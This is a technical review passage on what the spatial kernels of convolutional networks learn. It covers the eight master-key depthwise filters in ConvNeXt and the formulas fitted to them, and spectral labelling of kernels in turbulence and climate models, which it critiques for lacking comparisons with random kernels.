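Most of this work uses ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, an image classifier with 18 blocks. Lindeberg and colleagues describe its layout. Each block applies a separate 7 × 7 kernel to each channel, normalises the results across channels, mixes the channels with two 1 × 1 layers, and adds the result to the block's input. Within a block, only the 7 × 7 kernels combine information from different positions. Three blocks have 96 channels, three have 192, nine have 384 and three have 768, which makes 6,624 of these kernels in total.

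The kernels' shapes are easy to recognize, but their functions are not always clear because the kernels act on learned features instead of pixels. This is true even in the first block, because a standard convolution that moves in steps of four pixels processes the photograph first.

Babaiee and colleagues clustered depthwise kernels and found that the main groups resembled differences of Gaussians and their first and second derivatives. They later reported that these groups contained over 95% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 models and over 90% in the original ConvNeXt. A filter could belong to a group regardless of its width and even if it was quite noisy. *Neural Echos* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) compared the kernels with receptive fields in the mammalian retina and proposed starting weights based on them.

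### Moving filters between networks

If depthwise kernels take the same few shapes everywhere, a network should work about as well with another network's kernels as with its own. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* that depthwise filters tend towards general-purpose sets whatever the data, task or architecture. They tested this by moving filters between networks.

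Their main test repeats an experiment that Yosinski and colleagues published in 2014. Yosinski's group divided the ImageNet classes into man-made and natural objects and trained a network on one half. They copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. Accuracy fell when they copied more than about three layers, and many researchers concluded that later layers specialise in their task.

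Babaiee and colleagues copied only the depthwise filters from a ConvNeXt Tiny model trained on man-made objects to one trained on natural objects. Accuracy on natural objects was 86.9% with or without the copied filters, even when every layer's filters were copied. Shuffling the filters across layers reduced it to 86.2%. Using only the filters from the first three layers, repeated through the rest of the network, gave 86.9%.

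The results differ from those of 2014 partly because the tests froze different weights. Yosinski's group froze whole layers, including the weights that combine channels, while the ConvNeXt test left all the 1 × 1 layers free to adapt. When Babaiee and colleagues froze the 1 × 1 layers of a smaller model and trained everything else, accuracy on food photographs fell from 87.6% to 63.6%. The frozen weights came from a network trained on the same photographs, so specialisation in another task can't explain the drop. They suspect that training has difficulty fitting new weights around frozen 1 × 1 layers.

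They also moved filters between seven datasets, using the small ConvNeXt Femto model. The table shows the results for recognising breeds of cats and dogs from 3,680 training images.

| Source of the frozen filters | Images in the source dataset | Accuracy on breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 36.3% |
| Flowers | 2,000 | 45.2% |
| The same breeds, from an earlier run | 4,000 | 52.4% |
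| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 56.8% |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 5,000 | 60.0% |
| Food | 75,000 | 61.9% |
| Sketches | 50,000 | 63.9% |

Filters learned from hand-drawn sketches worked better for photographs of cats and dogs than filters learned from such photographs, which is good evidence that the filters aren't specific to the subject of their training images. Babaiee and colleagues also conclude that larger datasets consistently produce better filters. That holds for most of the pairs they tested, but here the ImageNet filters did worse than filters from a dataset of 5,000 images.

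Filters also transferred between architectures. HorNet is a depthwise network with quite different blocks, and its ImageNet filters raised accuracy on the breeds to between 58.8% and 63.3%, depending on the size of the source model. Because the two networks have different numbers of channels, Babaiee and colleagues put all of HorNet's filters in one list and took as many as they needed from the beginning of the list, so a filter could end up at a quite different depth from where it was learned.

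None of these tests included frozen random filters, so they don't show how much any reasonable set of fixed filters would have achieved.

### Reducing thousands of filters to eight

The hypothesis left the number of shapes open. In 2025, Babaiee and colleagues searched for the smallest set that could replace all the 7 × 7 filters of a trained network.

They first collected depthwise filters from many public models, subtracted each filter's mean and scaled it to length 1. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it from the compressed version. Theirs compressed the 49 weights of each filter to one number between 0 and 1. They then ran the second half of the autoencoder on 50 evenly spaced numbers from that range to produce 50 candidate filters.

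Next, they replaced every filter in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its closest match. For a learned filter y and a candidate x whose weights sum to zero and have length 1, the best scaled and offset copy is

a·x + b, with a = Σ xᵢyᵢ and b = the mean of y.

The closest match is the candidate with the highest absolute correlation with y. Because a may be negative, the same candidate can replace both a bright spot and a dark one. The offset b acts as a broad, flat blur, so each replacement combines a candidate with a second filter.

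Babaiee and colleagues then removed candidates one at a time. In each round, they left out each remaining candidate in turn, measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet, and discarded the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left and fell steeply below eight. They took the best ten, added four similar candidates for each, and repeated the process on these 50, ending with eight filters.

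With these eight, the network's accuracy was 76.7% without retraining, compared with 83.0% for the original filters. With the evenly spaced candidates, accuracy had been 75.4% for all 50, 66.9% for 25 and 1.0% for ten. A search on the smaller Pico model found a similar set of eight.

Larger networks lost less accuracy. ConvNeXt V2 Huge has 49,632 depthwise filters, and replacing them with copies of the eight filters reduced its accuracy from 86.3% to 82.8%. The eight filters also worked in HorNet Tiny, though accuracy fell from 82.3% to 76.0%. A set of 25 evenly spaced candidates reached 78.3% in HorNet Tiny, so the set of eight is partly fitted to ConvNeXt.

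Babaiee and colleagues conclude that depthwise filters mostly converge to scaled and offset copies of the eight filters. Their evidence is the networks' accuracy after the copies replace the learned filters. This shows that the differences between the two reduce accuracy only to a limited extent, but not how large the differences are. The eight filters are also outputs of an autoencoder that encodes each filter as a single number, so they all lie on one curve in a 49-dimensional space. Like the centre of a cluster, they leave out whatever is peculiar to individual filters.

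### A formula for each filter

Babaiee and colleagues compared four of the eight filters with Gaussians, their derivatives and a difference of Gaussians by plotting them side by side. Lindeberg and colleagues assigned a formula to each of the eight. All the formulas use a version of the Gaussian designed for pixel grids,

T(x, y) = T₁(x; σₓ)·T₁(y; σ_y), with T₁(n; σ) = exp(−σ²)·Iₙ(σ²),

where Iₙ is a modified Bessel function. The variance of T₁ on the grid is exactly σ². In the table, the third column gives the two most prominent weights that Babaiee and colleagues printed for each filter, and the last column gives the number of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's filters that are closest to each formula.

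| Filter | Formula | Main weights | Closest network filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T(x, y+1) − T(x, y) | 0.94, −0.23 | 164 |
| 2 | T(x, y) − T(x−1, y) | 0.85, −0.46 | 132 |
| 3 | T(x, y) − T(x, y−1) | 0.88, −0.36 | 211 |
| 4 | T(x+1, y) − T(x, y) | 0.87, −0.35 | 167 |
| 5 | [T(x+1, y) − T(x−1, y)]/2 | 0.54, −0.53 | 154 |
| 6 | [T(x, y+1) − T(x, y−1)]/2 | 0.68, −0.47 | 705 |
| 7 | single pixel − γ·∇²T | 0.98, −0.07 | 915 |
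| 8 | T(x, y) | 0.92, 0.16 | 4,176 |

Filter 8 is a small blur. Filter 7 sharpens by keeping the central pixel and subtracting γ times the Laplacian of a blur, with γ ≈ 0.52. Filters 5 and 6 are first derivatives of a Gaussian in the horizontal and vertical directions. Filters 1 to 4 are also first differences of a blur, but between adjacent pixels, so their centres lie half a pixel to one side.

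With σ = 0.6, the formula for Filter 8 has a correlation above 0.99 with the printed weights. But a blur this narrow is easy to match. A filter with a single non-zero pixel has a correlation of 0.93 with Filter 8 and 0.99 with Filter 7. Even the blurring filter and the sharpening filter have a correlation of 0.91 with each other, because one central weight dominates both.

Filters 1 to 4 fit worse. Their formulas give the two main pixels weights of equal size and opposite sign, whatever the widths, but in each extracted filter one weight is much larger than the other. This limits the correlation with the formula to about 0.85 for Filter 1 and to between 0.91 and 0.95 for the other three. Filter 1 has a higher correlation, 0.95, with a filter whose only nonzero pixel is next to the centre. Such a filter shifts a channel by one position, so Filter 1 is at least as close to a shift as to a derivative.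 Lindeberg and colleagues noticed the same imbalance in the filters' centres, which lie 0.6 or 0.7 pixels from the middle instead of the expected 0.5.

Filter 5 is in between, with a correlation of about 0.94 with the formula. Its weights decrease from 0.54 to 0.20 one pixel further out but then stay at 0.20 up to the edge of the kernel, where a Gaussian derivative of this size would be close to zero.

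The last column of the table shows that derivatives are a minority. About 77% of the network's filters are closest to Filter 7 or 8, and only 23% to any of the six differences. Vertical differences are more common than horizontal ones, with 705 filters closest to Filter 6 and 154 to Filter 5. The counts include poor matches, because every filter is counted under its closest match.

### Choosing the widths

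The formulas do not specify the widths σₓ and σ_y. Lindeberg and colleagues fit them in six ways, grouped into four methods. Methods A and B match how far the weights spread from the centre, method C minimises absolute differences, and method D minimises squared differences.

Spread here means the variance of position across the kernel, with each pixel counted in proportion to the absolute value of its weight. The small irregular weights near the edge of a learned filter inflate this variance because each is multiplied by the square of its distance from the centre. To limit their influence, Lindeberg and colleagues multiplied the weights by a window of the same shape as the formula. If the window has the same width as the derivative, the windowed variance of a continuous first derivative of a Gaussian is 3σ²/2 in the direction of the derivative and σ²/2 across it.

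Method A solves these equations for σ. Filter 5 has windowed variances of 1.73 and 0.32, which gives σₓ = √(2 × 1.73/3) = 1.07 and σ_y = √(2 × 0.32) = 0.80. Method B calculates the spread of the formula on the pixel grid and adjusts σ until that spread matches the filter's, which gives σₓ = 1.11 and σ_y = 0.95. The results differ because a filter this narrow covers too few pixels for the continuous equations to be accurate.

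Lindeberg and colleagues then replaced all the filters in the trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with scaled and offset copies of the eight formulas and measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet.

| Method | What it matches | Separate widths | Same width both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spread, continuous equations | 64.0% | – |
| B | Spread, on the pixel grid | 65.7% | – |
| C | Absolute differences | 62.7% | 61.0% |
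| D | Squared differences | 62.3% | 63.8% |

Method B, which matches spread, was the best. Even within Method D, a smaller squared error didn't predict better accuracy: the version with separate widths fits the filters at least as closely as the version with one width, yet the network was 1.5 points less accurate with it. The advantage of matching spread is clear only for Method B, because Method A and the single-width version of Method D are practically tied. (Filter 7 has an extra parameter, and its widths came from minimising differences in every case.)

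One possible reason is that a least-squares fit distorts the widths to get closer to the irregular outer weights, which the formulas can't reproduce. Those weights have little effect on Method B, which is better if they differ from filter to filter and contribute little to the network's output.

### Swapped in or trained around

The table shows the main results for ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. For the first column of results, the researchers replaced only the filters of a trained network. For the second, Lindeberg and colleagues fixed the filters at the start and trained the rest of the network for 300 passes through ImageNet. Those figures are averages of three runs.

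| Spatial filters | Swapped into the trained network | Frozen, rest of network trained |
|---|---|---|
| Learned filters | 83.0% | 82.8% (not frozen) |
| Eight extracted filters | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Eight formulas (Method B) | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Ten evenly spaced candidates | 1.0% | – |
| Eight random filters | 0.1% | – |

The formulas are 17 points worse than the learned filters when swapped into a trained network, but only a quarter of a point worse when the network is trained with them. In a swapped network, the 1 × 1 layers are still fitted to the original filters, and errors can build up over 18 blocks.

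The 1 × 1 layers can adapt during training, and they have far more weights than the spatial filters. In each of the last three blocks, the 768 kernels have 37,632 weights in total. Mixing 768 channels into 768 others takes 589,824, and the 1 × 1 layers in these blocks have more than that because they expand the number of channels in between. These layers can change the strength of each filter's output, combine outputs in new ways, and send a signal to whichever channel has the most useful kernel. Linse and colleagues point out that if two channels exchange kernels, the neighbouring 1 × 1 layers can undo the exchange by reordering their own weights. The number of kernels of each type in a layer therefore matters, but in principle it does not matter which channel has which.

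The swap is thus the stricter test of resemblance. It shows that the formulas capture much of what the filters do, but score 11 points lower than the eight filters they describe. Both sets had the best scale and offset for each replacement, so the loss must come from the shapes. The unequal weights in Filters 1 to 4 and the irregular edges of Filters 5 and 6 are likely causes. Swapping in the formulas for one type of filter at a time would show which types cause the loss.

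The random filters are a weak comparison, even though accuracy with them was only 0.1%, the level expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. If the random weights are independent, the best of eight random 7 × 7 filters accounts for only about 7% of the variance of a given filter, so this swap destroys nearly everything the network has learned. The ten evenly spaced candidates are more informative because they came from an autoencoder trained on real filters, and accuracy with them was still only 1.0%. It is therefore not enough for a set of filters to resemble learned filters in general. The set has to include certain shapes.

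The runs with frozen filters also started with information from networks that had learned their filters. Lindeberg and colleagues gave each channel whichever of the eight types was closest to that channel's filter in a fully trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. All the other starting weights came from a pretrained model that had learned its own spatial filters while learning to fill in hidden parts of images.

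This help probably accounts for only a small part of the accuracy. Babaiee and colleagues report that pretraining raises the ordinary network's accuracy from 82.5% to 82.9%. That gain is larger than the difference between formulas and learned filters, so a fair comparison must start both networks the same way, as Lindeberg and colleagues did. Babaiee and colleagues list no pretrained version of HorNet Tiny, which reached 81.8% with the eight frozen filters and 82.3% with ordinary training. The earlier result for shuffled filters suggests that the assignment of types isn't critical either, although nobody has trained the network with types assigned at random.

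Lindeberg and colleagues also ran a version in which training could adjust the widths in the formulas. Accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 82.6%, but the widths changed considerably. Filter 8's widths averaged about 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the network used blurs of many sizes where the frozen version had one. They conclude that the shapes matter more than their exact parameters. The result would also be consistent with a network that doesn't depend much on its spatial filters.

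### Frozen random filters

Training around frozen filters gives evidence for a particular set only if other sets do worse. Gavrikov and Keuper froze random filters in ResNet-18 and several other ImageNet networks. ResNet-18, which has no 1 × 1 layer after its spatial filters to remix them, lost 35.3 points. The networks with such layers lost 3.2 to 8.2 points. They included two MobileNets, which are depthwise networks like ConvNeXt. Each figure comes from a single run.

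The large drop in ResNet-18's accuracy is mostly due to its lack of 1 × 1 layers. Adding one after every spatial layer, with the same number of random filters, raised accuracy from 38% to 61.3%. Using eight times as many filters raised it to 71.3%, close to the 73% from ordinary training.

In a depthwise network, each kernel acts on a different channel, so remixing works only if the preceding 1 × 1 layer sends nearly the same signal to several channels. This duplication uses up channels, which may be why wide networks work better with random filters.

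Most of the 82.5% accuracy that ConvNeXt V2 Tiny achieves with frozen formulas is therefore not evidence for the formulas. The relevant comparison is with random filters in the same network, which neither Babaiee and colleagues nor Lindeberg and colleagues tested. Results from other networks suggest that random filters would reduce accuracy by several points, compared with a quarter of a point for the formulas. The difference could well be larger in ConvNeXt, since it has 7 × 7 kernels and Gavrikov and Keuper found that random filters do worse as kernels grow.

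They say this is because large learned filters vary mostly near the centre. Seven of the eight extracted filters have nearly all their strength within one pixel of the centre. Random kernels with a realistic covariance work well, which suggests that a random filter sharing only this property might do almost as well as a formula. Freezing ConvNeXt's filters as small random patterns concentrated at the centre would distinguish the two explanations.

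On small datasets, fixed filters can be better than learned ones. The table shows ConvNeXt Femto's accuracy on four datasets in experiments by Babaiee and colleagues.

| Dataset | Training images | Learned filters | Frozen ImageNet filters | Eight frozen filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 96.9% | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| STL-10 | 5,000 | 80.4% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 3,680 | 36.3% | 56.0% | 66.4% |
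| Flowers | 2,040 | 66.0% | 73.2% | 77.7% |

Not all of the 30-point gain on cat and dog breeds is due to the shapes of the eight filters. Frozen filters from an earlier run on the same images had already raised accuracy from 36.3% to 52.4%, more than half of the gain. With so few images, learning the spatial filters together with everything else seems to reduce accuracy, and any decent fixed set avoids that. The further 14 points from the eight filters are better evidence that their shapes matter. Linse and colleagues also found that frozen edge filters did better than frozen random ones on the same flower photographs, which supports this.

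Other known filters can work too. In *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex*, Passi, Kazemian and Bonner (2024) built a network that uses fixed wavelet filters and learns only how to combine them. It rivalled a conventionally trained network at predicting how the human visual cortex responds to natural scenes. Although this task differs from classifying ImageNet, the result means that success with frozen Gaussian derivatives doesn't show that they are better than wavelets.

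### Not a set of Gabor functions

As a set, the eight extracted filters don't look like a typical Gabor bank. Such a bank, like the one Alekseev and Bobe used to initialize their networks, has filters at eight orientations and several frequencies. The six extracted difference filters all point along the rows or columns of the pixel grid, and Filters 7 and 8 have no orientation. None of the eight has the three or more parallel stripes of a typical Gabor function. Filters 5 and 6 could individually pass for Gabor functions, because an odd Gabor function with one ripple is almost identical to the first derivative of a Gaussian.

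Having only two directions is less of a limitation than it seems. The derivative in any direction φ is a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical derivatives,

∂_φ = cos φ·∂ₓ + sin φ·∂_y,

so a network that applies both to similar signals can respond to edges at every angle. For thin lines it would need second derivatives, which Filters 1 to 4 can provide along the rows and columns by subtraction. A diagonal line also requires the mixed derivative ∂ₓ∂_y, which is not in the set. Lindeberg and colleagues suggest adding it as a ninth filter to see whether accuracy improves.

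Lindeberg and colleagues measured alignment with the grid on the eight extracted filters, not on all 6,624 originals. A first derivative at 45° has a correlation of 0.71 with both the horizontal and the vertical first derivatives. If the trained network contains some diagonal filters, the search would have replaced them with Filter 5 or 6, and the loss of accuracy might have been too small for the search to keep a diagonal candidate. The eight filters therefore show that a network can do without diagonal kernels with a modest loss of accuracy, but not that it never learns them.

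These findings are also consistent with the Gabor-like filters in the first layers of AlexNet and InceptionV1, which act directly on the photograph. In ConvNeXt, the layer that acts on the photograph is an ordinary convolution, and neither the search for the eight filters nor the fits to them included it.

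## Turbulence models and their low-pass and high-pass kernels

In a turbulent fluid, spatial frequency corresponds to the size of the eddies, so a low-pass or high-pass kernel might have a direct physical meaning. *Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network System* (Lee and You, 2019) applied Fourier analysis to the layer outputs of a network that predicts the wake behind a cylinder. *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure* (Subel, Guan and colleagues, 2022) applied it to kernels instead.

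### Eddies too small to simulate

A flow simulation divides the fluid into a grid and cannot represent eddies smaller than the grid spacing. Those eddies still affect the larger ones, because the equations multiply flow variables together. Suppose a quantity is 1 at one point and 3 at the next, and a coarse grid stores only the average, 2. Squaring that average gives 4, but the average of the two squares is 5. The coarse simulation's result is 1 too low, and it needs an estimate of that error to stay accurate.

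Subel and colleagues trained networks to make this estimate for two-dimensional turbulence. Their full simulations used up to 2,048 × 2,048 grid points. The coarse ones used 128 × 128 points and time steps ten times as long, which means up to 2,560 times fewer calculations. The missing term is

Π = N(ω̄, ψ̄) − ⟨N(ω, ψ)⟩,

where ω is the vorticity (how fast the fluid spins at each point), ψ is the stream function (whose contours the flow follows), and N describes how the flow carries vorticity along. The bars and the angle brackets both mean blurring with a Gaussian and then moving to the coarse grid. The network receives the two coarse fields and predicts Π. A full simulation supplies the right answers, and training minimises the squared error over 2,000 snapshots.

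The network has 11 convolutional layers, with a ReLU after each one except the last. The nine hidden layers, layers 2 to 10, have 64 channels each. Each has a separate 5 × 5 kernel for every pair of input and output channels, which makes 64² = 4,096 kernels per layer.

### Sorting the kernels by their spectra

Subel and colleagues saw no physical meaning in the weights themselves. They padded each 5 × 5 kernel with zeros to fill the 128 × 128 grid and examined the magnitude of its Fourier transform. They grouped similar spectra with k-means, which divides data into a chosen number of clusters, each centred on the average of its members. In layers 2 and 10, they interpreted the cluster centres as low-pass, band-pass and high-pass filters. The published version, *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling* (2023), adds Gabor filters to this list.

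In Rice University's *Scientific AI’s ‘black box’ is no match for 200-year-old method*, senior researcher Pedram Hassanzadeh said the network was "doing what a physicist or mathematician might have tried to do".

However, the method makes any small kernel look orderly. Padding turns 25 weights into 16,384 spectral values without adding information. The spectrum is smooth because a kernel five pixels wide cannot produce fine spectral detail, so even a random 5 × 5 kernel has a smooth spectrum with a few broad peaks. K-means will also divide the spectra of random kernels into clusters whose centres look cleaner than their members.

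### Retraining one layer for a new flow

The retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. A network trained on one flow often fails on another, and researchers usually adapt it by retraining the last few layers on a little data from the new flow. For three pairs of flows, Subel and colleagues tried retraining each hidden layer alone, every pair of layers and every group of three, using 200 snapshots instead of 2,000. In the table, Re is the Reynolds number, which is higher when viscosity matters less and the eddies extend to smaller sizes. The wavenumber k is the number of waves that fit across the domain, up to 64 on the coarse grid.

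| Case | Original flow | New flow | Best to retrain | Worst single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decaying, Re = 32,000 | Forced at k = 4, Re = 10,000 | Layers 2 and 5 | 10 (no improvement) |
| 2 | Forced at k = 4, Re = 1,000 | Forced at k = 4, Re = 100,000 | Layer 2 | 7 (clearly worse than layer 2) |
| 3 | Forced at k = 25, Re = 20,000 | Forced at k = 4, Re = 20,000 | Layer 2 | 10 (almost as good as layer 2) |

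The main test ran a long coarse simulation with the network in it and compared its kinetic energy at each wavenumber with that of the full simulation. Without retraining, the energy was wrong in all three cases, especially above k = 10. Retraining the best layers corrected the energy almost as well as training a new network on 2,000 snapshots of the new flow. In Case 1, retraining layer 2 alone removed most of the error.

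Rice University reports that more than 99% of about 40,000 kernels stayed similar after retraining, but most of that figure follows from the method. If only layer 2 is retrained, the other layers, which contain 89% of the kernels, are frozen, so they cannot change.

Subel and colleagues plotted the four kernels that changed most in each case. In layer 2, relatively inactive kernels became clear low-pass filters, with one exception in Case 1. In layer 10, inactive or complicated kernels became different complicated kernels, some of them band-pass or high-pass.

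They attribute the success of retraining layer 2 to the change in the flow. Π differed between the original and the new flow at large scales in all three cases, so the network had to change its output there. They checked this by comparing the average spectrum of the last hidden layer's outputs before and after retraining. Retraining layer 2 changed that spectrum at most wavenumbers, including the lowest. Retraining layer 10 left it almost unchanged at all wavenumbers in Case 1, and below k = 10 in the other two cases.

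They also tested whether individual kernels have the effect expected from their spectra. They gave the original and retrained networks the same input and compared the outputs of a channel with a changed kernel. A new low-pass kernel in layer 2 changed the output only up to about k = 20, and a new high-pass kernel in layer 10 changed it only at high wavenumbers. The cut-off near k = 20 is about what a kernel of this size allows. On a grid of 128 points, averaging over five neighbouring points halves the amplitude of a wave at k ≈ 16 and removes it at k ≈ 26.

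Case 3 fits the explanation less well than the others. Π gained large-scale structure with no noticeable change at small scales, so retraining layer 10 should have failed. Retraining that layer did give a lower correlation between predicted and true Π than retraining any other, but the simulation that used the retrained layer still had nearly the right energy spectrum.

Layer 2 was also easier to retrain. Subel and colleagues shifted the weights of one or two layers in two random directions and measured the loss on data from the new flow. The loss stayed lower and varied more smoothly for layer 2 (or 2 and 5) than for the deepest layers. Retraining layer 2 reduced the loss fastest. They note that no complete theory predicts which layers learn which scales, and that the best layer to retrain may be specific to their network and flows.

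### Ocean eddies and atmospheric waves

In *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models*, Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis for a simplified ocean with two layers of water. Their network has nine convolutional layers, again with 64 channels and 5 × 5 kernels, and receives the velocities in both layers of water on a 64 × 64 grid. They trained it separately on four flows, two with round eddies and two with long jets. Clustering the kernels in layer 2 of the network gave low-pass, Gabor and high-pass filters for all four flows, and Darman and colleagues say that these types alone do not distinguish one flow from another.

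They then located the peak of each of the 4,096 spectra in layer 2. Most peaks were at the centre of the frequency plane, where both frequencies are zero, or at its corners, where both are as high as the grid allows. They labelled these kernels low-pass and high-pass, respectively. Gabor filters were less common and had no preferred direction.

Next they retrained layer 2 of the network trained on one eddy flow, using 2% or 10% of the data from each of the other flows. Before retraining, the channels' outputs were too weak in every layer, and so was the predicted effect of the small eddies. In the retrained kernels, the peaks that stayed in place were taller, and many of the others had moved to lower wavenumbers.

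This agrees with the new low-pass filters in the earlier study, but "many" is hard to interpret without a count of the upward moves. A kernel that starts at the highest frequency can only move down, and one that starts at zero can only move up. Random changes that left the overall distribution unchanged would move as many kernels from the highest frequency to zero as from zero to the highest frequency.

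The atmospheric study has a simpler, one-dimensional setting. Winds in the tropical stratosphere reverse direction in a cycle of about 28 months, driven partly by waves too small for climate models to resolve. In *Explainable Offline-Online Training of Neural Networks for Parameterizations*, Pahlavan, Hassanzadeh and Alexander (2023) trained a 12-layer network to predict the force of these waves from the wind at 37 heights. Each hidden layer has 15 channels, and the kernels are five weights long.

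Each kernel was padded to 37 values, and the wavenumber at which its spectrum peaks was recorded as k*. This value can be anything from 0 to 18.

| Peak wavenumber k* | Label | Share of all kernels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 18 | Low-pass and high-pass | About 45% together |
| 5 and 13 | Band-pass | About 20% together |
| The other 15 values | – | About 35% together |

Pahlavan and colleagues connect these filters to the physics of the waves. A wave loses most of its momentum near the height where the wind speed matches the wave's, so the network needs local detail, which high-pass kernels supply. The force at one height also depends on all the wind below it, which they connect with the averaging done by low-pass kernels. But a single kernel averages over only five heights. The network can use the whole profile because it has 12 layers, regardless of the type of filters they contain.

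Pahlavan and colleagues trained the network on either 100 years or 18 months of data. With only 18 months, the simulated wind cycle became unrealistic and the number of kernels with each peak wavenumber changed. They then retrained layers 2 and 11 to match 85 long-term statistics of the wind, such as the period and strength of the cycle. The cycle became realistic again, and the kernel counts moved back towards those of the network trained on 100 years. Small shifts in these counts could be noise, because each layer has only 225 kernels. In a random sample of that size, a share of 20% would have a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points.

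### Why untrained kernels also look low-pass or high-pass

A symmetric kernel with three weights, (a, b, a), has the frequency response

H(ω) = b + 2a·cos ω.

As ω goes from 0 to π, cos ω falls steadily from 1 to −1, so H moves steadily from b + 2a to b − 2a, and its magnitude is greatest at one end or the other. If a and b have the same sign, the peak is at zero frequency and the kernel is low-pass by this test. If they have opposite signs, the peak is at the highest frequency and the kernel is high-pass. If a and b are random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative, half the kernels are low-pass and half are high-pass without any training.

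Without symmetry, a kernel (a, b, c) has

|H(ω)|² = (a − c)² + b² + 2b(a + c)·cos ω + 4ac·cos²ω.

The frequency response of a kernel with weights (a, b, c) peaks strictly between zero and the highest frequency only if a and c have opposite signs and |b(a + c)| < 4|ac|. When the three weights are independent Gaussians, 40% of kernels peak in between, 30% peak at zero frequency and 30% peak at the highest frequency.

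Longer kernels can peak in the middle of the frequency range even when they are symmetric. For example, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1)/4 responds most strongly to one cycle per four pixels. The strength of the response mirrors itself around both ends of the range, 0 and π, so the curve is always flat there, and each end is normally either a peak or a trough. Peaks between the ends can fall at any frequency, so they spread out over many values.

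This affects how remarkable it is that 45% of the gravity-wave kernels peak at wavenumber 0 or 18. The comparable figure for random kernels with three weights is 60%. If peaks were equally likely at all 19 wavenumbers, it would be only 11%, and the observed 45% would be striking. For random kernels with five weights, the figure should lie between these two, and a short simulation would give the exact value.

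Flipping the sign of every second weight turns a low-pass kernel into a high-pass one and moves a peak from ω to π − ω. If the weights are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric about zero, the flip leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so their peaks are distributed symmetrically around the middle frequency, π/2. The four most common wavenumbers in the atmospheric study nearly have this symmetry. On the 37-point grid, the flip moves k* to 18.5 − k*, which pairs 0 with 18 and 5 with 13 to within half a wavenumber. Either training or the random starting weights could have produced these pairs.

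In two dimensions, the sign flip gives a sharper test of whether training has changed the distribution of peaks. A random 5 × 5 kernel is as likely to peak at zero frequency in one direction and the highest frequency in the other as to peak at zero in both. An untrained layer should therefore have as many peaks at the midpoints of the frequency plane's edges as at its centre or corners. Darman and colleagues describe concentrations at the centre and corners but mention none at the edges. If the trained layers have fewer peaks at the edges, training has changed the distribution. Plotting the same histogram before training would confirm this.

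None of these three studies makes this comparison with untrained kernels in its main text. Without it, low-pass and high-pass kernels are weak evidence that the network has learned physics. Band-pass and Gabor-like kernels are not much stronger evidence, since two-fifths of random three-weight kernels also peak at intermediate frequencies.

Starting weights can matter even in networks that perform well. *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2026) finds that the weights of networks trained to satisfy physical equations look almost like independent Gaussian numbers, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 between two training runs. These were full weight matrices, not convolution kernels, but they show that a network can solve a physics problem without any visible order in its weights.

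A filter's label also leaves out information that its weights contain. In *An Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Fluid Dynamics*, Agyei-Baah, Rahman and Smith (2026) trained a single three-weight kernel on a simple flow with no turbulence. It learned the standard formula for diffusion over one time step, (r, 1 − 2r, r), where r depends on the viscosity, the time step and the grid spacing. This kernel is low-pass for every r between 0 and ½, so the fluid's viscosity can't be determined from the label, but it can be calculated from the weights if the time step and grid spacing are known.

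### What the changes during training show

The objection applies much less to the retraining results, because they compare each kernel with its own earlier version. In layer 2, 11 of the 12 most-changed kernels became low-pass. By the symmetry argument, at most a quarter of random 5 × 5 kernels peak at zero frequency in both directions. If the 12 kernels were independent and random, the chance that at least 11 would peak there would be at most about two in a million. They are not fully independent, since the same data changed all four kernels in each case, but kernel size alone cannot explain why layer 2 gained low-pass filters and layer 10 did not. The changes in the channels' outputs and the improved simulations don't depend on how the kernels are labelled.

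The reason the new kernels are low-pass is less certain. Each weight's update depends on the inputs under it, so if the input varies little over five pixels, all the weights in a kernel change by similar amounts. Suppose the inputs under five weights are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 and the error is 1. The update is then proportional to (10, 11, 12, 13, 14), which has a response of 60 at zero frequency and 12 at the highest. Smooth inputs therefore move kernels towards low-pass shapes, even when the error contains small-scale structure.

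Turbulent flows have most of their energy at large scales, so the inputs to layer 2 are probably smooth, while layer 10 may receive inputs with more fine detail. The smooth inputs could explain why layer 2 gained low-pass filters. Case 2 gives this explanation some support, because layer 2 still gained low-pass filters when the two flows differed mainly at smaller scales. But Π also changed at large scales, which could explain the filters instead. Retraining on a flow that differs only at small scales would separate the two explanations. If layer 2 still gained low-pass filters, the smooth inputs would be the more likely cause.

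Training one architecture in two ways also avoids the problem of kernel size. Oommen, Khodakarami and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Turbulent Flows with Generative Models*, with a network that sharpens or forecasts turbulent flows. The ordinary version minimised the squared error, which depends mostly on large eddies because they have most of the energy. Its predictions were too smooth. The other version also had to fool a second network trained to tell predictions from real flows. On images of an air jet, adding the second network reduced the error in the energy spectrum from 0.160 to 0.011.

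Oommen and colleagues averaged the spectra of the kernels in each block of both networks. The ordinary network's kernels suppressed high wavenumbers more strongly than the other network's. Since the two networks had the same layers and kernel sizes, the difference probably comes from the training objective. But an average spectrum can hide large differences between kernels, and without the spectra from before training, we can't tell which network changed more during training.

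Random controls are already used for other questions about flow models. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) measures how much a climate model's output changes when groups of weights shrink by 10%, and compares this with the effect of random changes. For one atmospheric model, the median ratio of the first effect to the second was 1.00, so shrinking the weights typically had no more effect than changing them randomly. For another, the ratio was 2.58. The raw effect alone would not have revealed this difference.

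### How the nonlinear steps mix frequencies

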